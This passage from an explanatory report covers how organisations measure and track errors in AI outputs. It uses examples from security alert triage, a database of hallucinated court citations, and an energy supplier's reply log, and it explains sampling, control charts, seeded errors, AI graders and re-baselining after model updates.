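| What does the alert itself show? | A server sent 400 gigabytes of encrypted data at 2 a.m. |
| What would explain it? | The nightly backup |
| Which record supports that? | The backup schedule lists this server, time and destination |
| Does anything not fit? | The usual backup is 100 gigabytes |
| Which searches found nothing? | A search for recent logins by server name, so the analyst repeats it by network address |

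If the backup had been its normal size, the schedule alone would have justified closing the alert. Because it was four times that size, the analyst needs to find out why or escalate the alert.

Checking the evidence is even more important when the AI recommends an action. Isolating a machine can stop an attacker, but it can also stop the company from taking orders. A wrong change to a firewall, which controls the traffic entering and leaving a network, can cut off a customer. A named person should approve such actions after seeing the evidence and the plan for undoing them. The assistant in the university SOC could only read information, so a mistaken investigation could not change any system.

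Waiting for approval can also be dangerous. One analyst told Thurner and colleagues that wrongly locking an account does little harm, because an administrator can unlock it the next day, while a delay may help an attacker. A SOC could let the AI lock ordinary accounts immediately but require approval for accounts that run important services.

### Finding the attacks among closed alerts

A SOC can look for missed attacks by having analysts re-examine a random sample of closed alerts. Attacks are rare, so the sample may not include any, but the chance that it does rises with the number the AI has missed. In the example of 10,000 alerts, AIDA closed 9,787, including three attacks. A sample of 300 closed alerts would have only a 9% chance of including any of the three. If the AI had missed 40 attacks, as Direct-Prompt did, the chance of including at least one would be about 70%.

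A sample with no attacks can also mislead reviewers. By the audit rule in the case on financial documents, finding no attacks in a sample of 300 closed alerts gives 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of closed alerts are attacks. But only 1% of all the alerts were attacks to begin with, so this result shows almost nothing about how many attacks the AI caught.

Planting test attacks is a much more efficient way to measure how often the AI misses attacks. The security team runs harmless imitations of real attacks, without telling the analysts, and counts how many of the resulting alerts the AI closes. If the AI escalates all of 60 separate test attacks, the team can be 95% confident that the AI misses fewer than 5% of attacks like those. The next case explains this method, known as seeded errors.

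The result applies only to attacks that resemble the planted ones. Canale's complete system detected 61% of simulated attacks in the main test, but only 17% of the kinds that Canale had left out when tuning it. The team should therefore keep planting new kinds of attack, including some that the people who configured the AI have not seen.

Random sampling can still find mistakes that nobody thought to test for, such as a model misreading one type of log. The team can improve its chances of finding them by taking more of the sample from cases closed after empty searches. Across the five methods in ALERT-BENCH, 18% of those cases were attacks, compared with about 9% of the other closed cases.

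## The database of false citations in court: tracking recurring errors over time

Sampling closed alerts shows a security team how well its AI is doing now, but finding out whether the same mistakes recur requires recording them in the same way for much longer. Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, has done this for the courts since April 2025, when he noticed how little data there was on hallucinations in legal work. By November 23, 2026, he had found 2,334 cases (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

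### What counts as an entry

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* lists decisions in which a court or tribunal discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions involving alleged but unconfirmed AI use, and Charlotin calls including them a judgment call. False citations that no court noticed don't appear.

The table shows the main categories of error and how often each occurs in the 50 newest decisions that Charlotin listed at the end of May 2026. One decision can involve several kinds of error, and two of the 50 have no category.

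| Category | What went wrong | Decisions, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | The case, law or exhibit does not exist | 42 |
| Misrepresented | The source is real but does not support the claim | 28 |
| False quotes | The quoted words are not in the source | 14 |
| Outdated advice | The filing relies on a decision that a later court overturned | 0 |

Fabrications may be recorded much more often than other kinds of error partly because they are the easiest to prove. Most entries also give the number of errors of each kind. For the Sullivan & Cromwell motion, Charlotin records two fabricated cases, one false quotation and one misrepresented case.

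### Fast growth, then a fall

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year. Charlotin listed 1,340 cases around April 22, 2026, and 1,455 on May 17.

The number of new cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 cases from the first quarter of 2026, 435 from the second, 376 from the third and 117 so far from the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools for the decline.

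The last figure covers less than eight weeks, and earlier quarters may be incomplete too, because some decisions take months to reach the database. The four figures add up to 1,390, which leaves 944 decisions from before 2026. Charlotin had found only 712 of those by late December 2025, so he added about a quarter of the 944 later. The 19% fall between the first and third quarters may shrink as he adds more decisions.

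### Who makes the errors and what happens to them

Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the database's 1,492 US entries in October 2026. People representing themselves accounted for 885 and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. Payments were recorded in 158 of the lawyers' entries, with a median of $3,000 and a maximum of about $110,000. These sums include opponents' legal fees as well as penalties.

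The database also shows that a warning doesn't always work. Charlotin numbers repeat entries from the same lawsuit, and one from New Mexico in May 2026 lists the outcome as "Warning (again)". The database is much less useful for comparing AI tools, because 466 of the 587 entries involving lawyers don't identify the tool.

### Why the database gives no error rate

Nobody knows how many court filings involve AI, so we can't calculate what share of them contain hallucinations. Suppose there were 100,000 AI-assisted filings in the first quarter of 2026 and 200,000 in the third. The share that led to an entry in the database would have fallen from 0.46% to 0.19%, a much bigger improvement than the 19% fall in cases. If the number of filings had dropped to 70,000 instead, the share would have risen to 0.54%.

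Comparisons between groups have the same problem. In Lee (2026), *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, people representing themselves account for 64% of confirmed and suspected cases, and lawyers for 18%. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes errors more often.

Detection has changed too. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools from the nonprofit Free Law Project that look up citations automatically, and Charlotin has built a reference checker. More errors will be found if judges and opponents use such tools, but fewer will reach a court if lawyers use them before filing. The count could therefore rise or fall even if AI systems made errors at the same rate as before.

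Lawyer Ex Machina's *How Do You Solve a Problem Like Hallucinations?* (2026) describes a proposal to make US courts report AI-related sanctions to a central office. That would make the list of known errors more complete but still omit filings without errors. The curl project, by contrast, could calculate its confirmation rate because it kept both correct and incorrect reports.

When the total number of references is known, researchers can measure an error rate, as they have for scientific papers. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references failed to match a known publication even before language models, for instance because of formatting errors, so the researchers measured how far the failure rate had risen above that earlier level. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.21 percentage points on the biology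 preprint site bioRxiv and 1.91 points on SSRN, a site for social science. Most affected papers had only a small share of false references, so a search for a few careless authors would have missed much of the problem.

### Keeping a better record inside a company

A company can calculate an error rate for its own outputs because it knows how many it has produced. Suppose an energy supplier uses an AI tool to draft 4,000 replies a week to customers' questions about their contracts. Every week a reviewer checks a random sample of 200 and logs each error.

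| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| The output | Reply 48213 |
| How the error came to light | Weekly random sample |
| Type of error | Outdated terms |
| Severity | High: the customer would have paid a £60 fee that no longer applies |
| Who caught it and when | The sample reviewer, before the reply went out |
| The source behind it | The 2024 contract |
| Model and prompt | Exact model version, prompt 12 |

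The supplier has to measure errors against the same unit each time. If six of the 200 replies contain one error each, the error rate is 3% of replies. If each reply makes ten claims, the same six errors amount to 0.3% of claims. A supplier that switched from replies to claims would appear to have improved tenfold.

Errors that customers report also belong in the log, but not in the error rate, because they, like Charlotin's cases, are only the errors that someone happened to notice.

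The list of error types should be short and based on errors that have occurred. It is most useful if each type calls for a different check. Hicks suggests a database lookup for an invented case, careful reading for a misstated one, a service that tracks overturned decisions for bad law, and a lawyer who knows the client for a weak argument. A category such as "hallucination" would combine errors that need different remedies.

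Recording the stage at which each error was caught shows which checks are weak. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references got past the moderators of one large preprint site. They also traced bioRxiv preprints to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the false references were still there.

### When a bad week is a signal

Some weeks will have more errors than others by chance. A control chart plots the weekly count against a limit that chance alone would rarely exceed. With 200 replies and a usual error rate of 3%, the average is six errors a week. The standard deviation is:

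√(200 × 0.03 × 0.97) ≈ 2.4

The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, or about 13.2. A week with 14 or more errors therefore probably means something has changed. If nothing had changed, such a week would occur about once in six years. About one week in four has eight or more errors, so a manager who demanded an explanation for each of those weeks would mostly be investigating random variation.

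A week with no errors is also rare, happening about once every eight years. It could mean that the tool has improved or that the reviewer has stopped checking properly.

The chart detects large changes well but small ones poorly. If the error rate doubled to 6%, about a third of weeks would produce a signal, so the supplier would probably notice within a month or so. If it rose to 4%, the first signal would take 32 weeks on average. A common additional rule, which treats eight weeks in a row above the average as a signal, helps detect such small changes.

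### Estimating the errors that reviewers missed

The chart counts only the errors that reviewers find. To estimate the rest, two people can check the same replies separately. If one finds 20 errors and the other finds 15, with 10 in common, they have found 25 different errors between them.

The second reviewer found ten of the first reviewer's 20, or half. If the second reviewer also found half of all the errors, the total is twice 15:

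20 × 15 / 10 = 30

About five errors therefore got past both reviewers. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. With numbers this small, the estimated total of about 30 errors could be off by about seven either way, though it can't be below the 25 already found.

The estimate is too low if both reviewers miss the same kinds of errors. Suppose the replies contain another 20 errors that a reviewer can see only by opening the customer's contract, and neither reviewer opens it. They still find 20 and 15 errors with ten in common, so the formula still gives 30, but the true total is 50. The estimate is also too low if some errors are easy for everyone to see, because both reviewers will find them and the large overlap will make it look as if few errors remain.

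The estimate can also be too high. If one reviewer checks the figures and the other checks the contract terms, they will have few findings in common even if both are thorough. The two reviewers therefore need to do the same task without seeing each other's findings, and someone has to remove false alarms before counting.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded errors

The supplier can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40 of 50, their catch rate is 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the test can't distinguish a reviewer who misses one error in three from one who misses one in nine. Halving the width of that interval would take about 200 planted errors.

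The result helps correct the weekly count. If reviewers find six errors in 200 replies and catch 80% of the errors present, the replies probably contained about 7.5. Because the catch rate is uncertain, the true figure could be between about 6.7 and 9, and chance in the sample adds further uncertainty.

The catch rate can differ greatly between types of error. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026), a Princeton study, identified five types in real court filings, planted errors of these types in excerpts from older legal briefs, and had AI models look for them. GPT-5, which could search the web and a free database of court decisions, caught 84.4% overall.

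| Planted error | How the researchers made it | Caught by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Changed the reference to an impossible one | More than 80% |
| Wrong case name | Swapped in the name or reference of another real case | More than 80% |
| Wrong page | Changed the page number | 52.8% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% |
| Misrepresented decision | Changed the meaning of what the court decided | 83.2% |

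The result for page numbers was poor partly because many are available only in paid databases. More careful checking would not have solved that problem.

The supplier should plant errors of the types already in its log, spreading them over several weeks so that reviewers don't learn when to expect them. It also needs a list of every planted error and a final step that removes them all, or false information from the test will reach customers.

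### Using an AI to grade the sample

Having an AI check the 200 replies would save time, but the error rate would then depend on the grader as well as on the tool. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that for every 100 errors present, GPT-5 reported about 207, of which 84 were real. Claude Opus 4.8, using a different set of tools, reported about 83, of which 63 were real. If a company replaced the first grader with the second, reported errors would fall by 60% even if the outputs stayed the same. The log should therefore also record the grader's version.

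False alarms would probably make up a larger share of the reports in ordinary work, because Liu and colleagues had planted errors in half of the excerpts from briefs. Gaps in the free database also caused some false alarms. When the database lacked a correct citation, GPT-5 wrongly reported the citation as false in 25% of cases, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 65.9%.

*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-6 Luna, a newer model, had to choose which summary matched the way a court had used an earlier case. When no summary was correct, the model could answer "none", but it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average stated confidence of 91%.

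Graders can agree and still be wrong. Jarmak points out that two graders that pass everything agree 100% of the time. Agreement can be strong evidence when models would be unlikely to make the same mistake. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) audited 69,557 citations from ten models and found that accuracy rose from 16.5% to 95.6% when three or more models gave the same citation. Models rarely invent the same reference by chance, but they can easily overlook the same missing exception in a contract.

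A person therefore has to grade some of the same outputs, and a random selection may contain too few errors to test the AI. In Jarmak's example, only two of 100 outputs are defective, so if the AI misses one, its measured catch rate drops by 50 percentage points. Choosing 40 routine, 40 borderline and 40 defective outputs gives a more stable result. The company then has to weight each group by its real share of the work, or it will greatly overestimate how common errors are.

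### Turning a pattern into a change

Suppose nine of the 24 errors in the supplier's last four samples came from the 2024 contract. The supplier should remove the old contract from the tool's sources, because asking reviewers to be more careful would leave the cause in place. It should also add an automated check that compares every fee in a reply with the current price list.

If the tool keeps leaving out exceptions, the supplier can change the prompt to require the tool to list them, then test the new prompt on the questions that caused the logged errors. If serious errors continue, for example in replies to customers who depend on medical equipment at home, the supplier should stop using the tool for those questions, even if its overall error rate is low.

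In May 2026, a court in Tulsa, Oklahoma, imposed a financial penalty over a fabricated case and ordered an audit of the firm's knowledge base to look for the cause, according to Charlotin.

After each change, the supplier can use the log to see whether that type of error becomes less common. The log averages only six errors a week across all types, so the supplier will need several weeks of data to tell.

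### A new baseline after every model update

An error rate measured with one version of a model may not apply to the next. Liu and colleagues gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight versions of ChatGPT. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early versions to 1.23% with an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. Newer versions also put more citations in each document, so the number of false citations per document could rise faster than the rate. Models from late 2026 may do much better, but a company can't assume that every update will improve its own results.

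An improvement also requires a new baseline. If an update cuts the supplier's error rate from 3% to 1%, the average falls to two errors a week and the limit to about 6.2, so seven errors in a week count as a signal. If the limit stayed at 14, a later rise from 1% to 4% could go unnoticed for months.

Before switching, the supplier can run both versions on the same set of past questions, including those that led to logged errors. It should then check a larger sample of the new version's replies. With 1,000 replies, a measured error rate of 3% is accurate to within about one percentage point. The supplier should also repeat the seeded-error test with the kinds of mistake the new version makes, because reviewers who were good at spotting the old kinds may miss the new ones.
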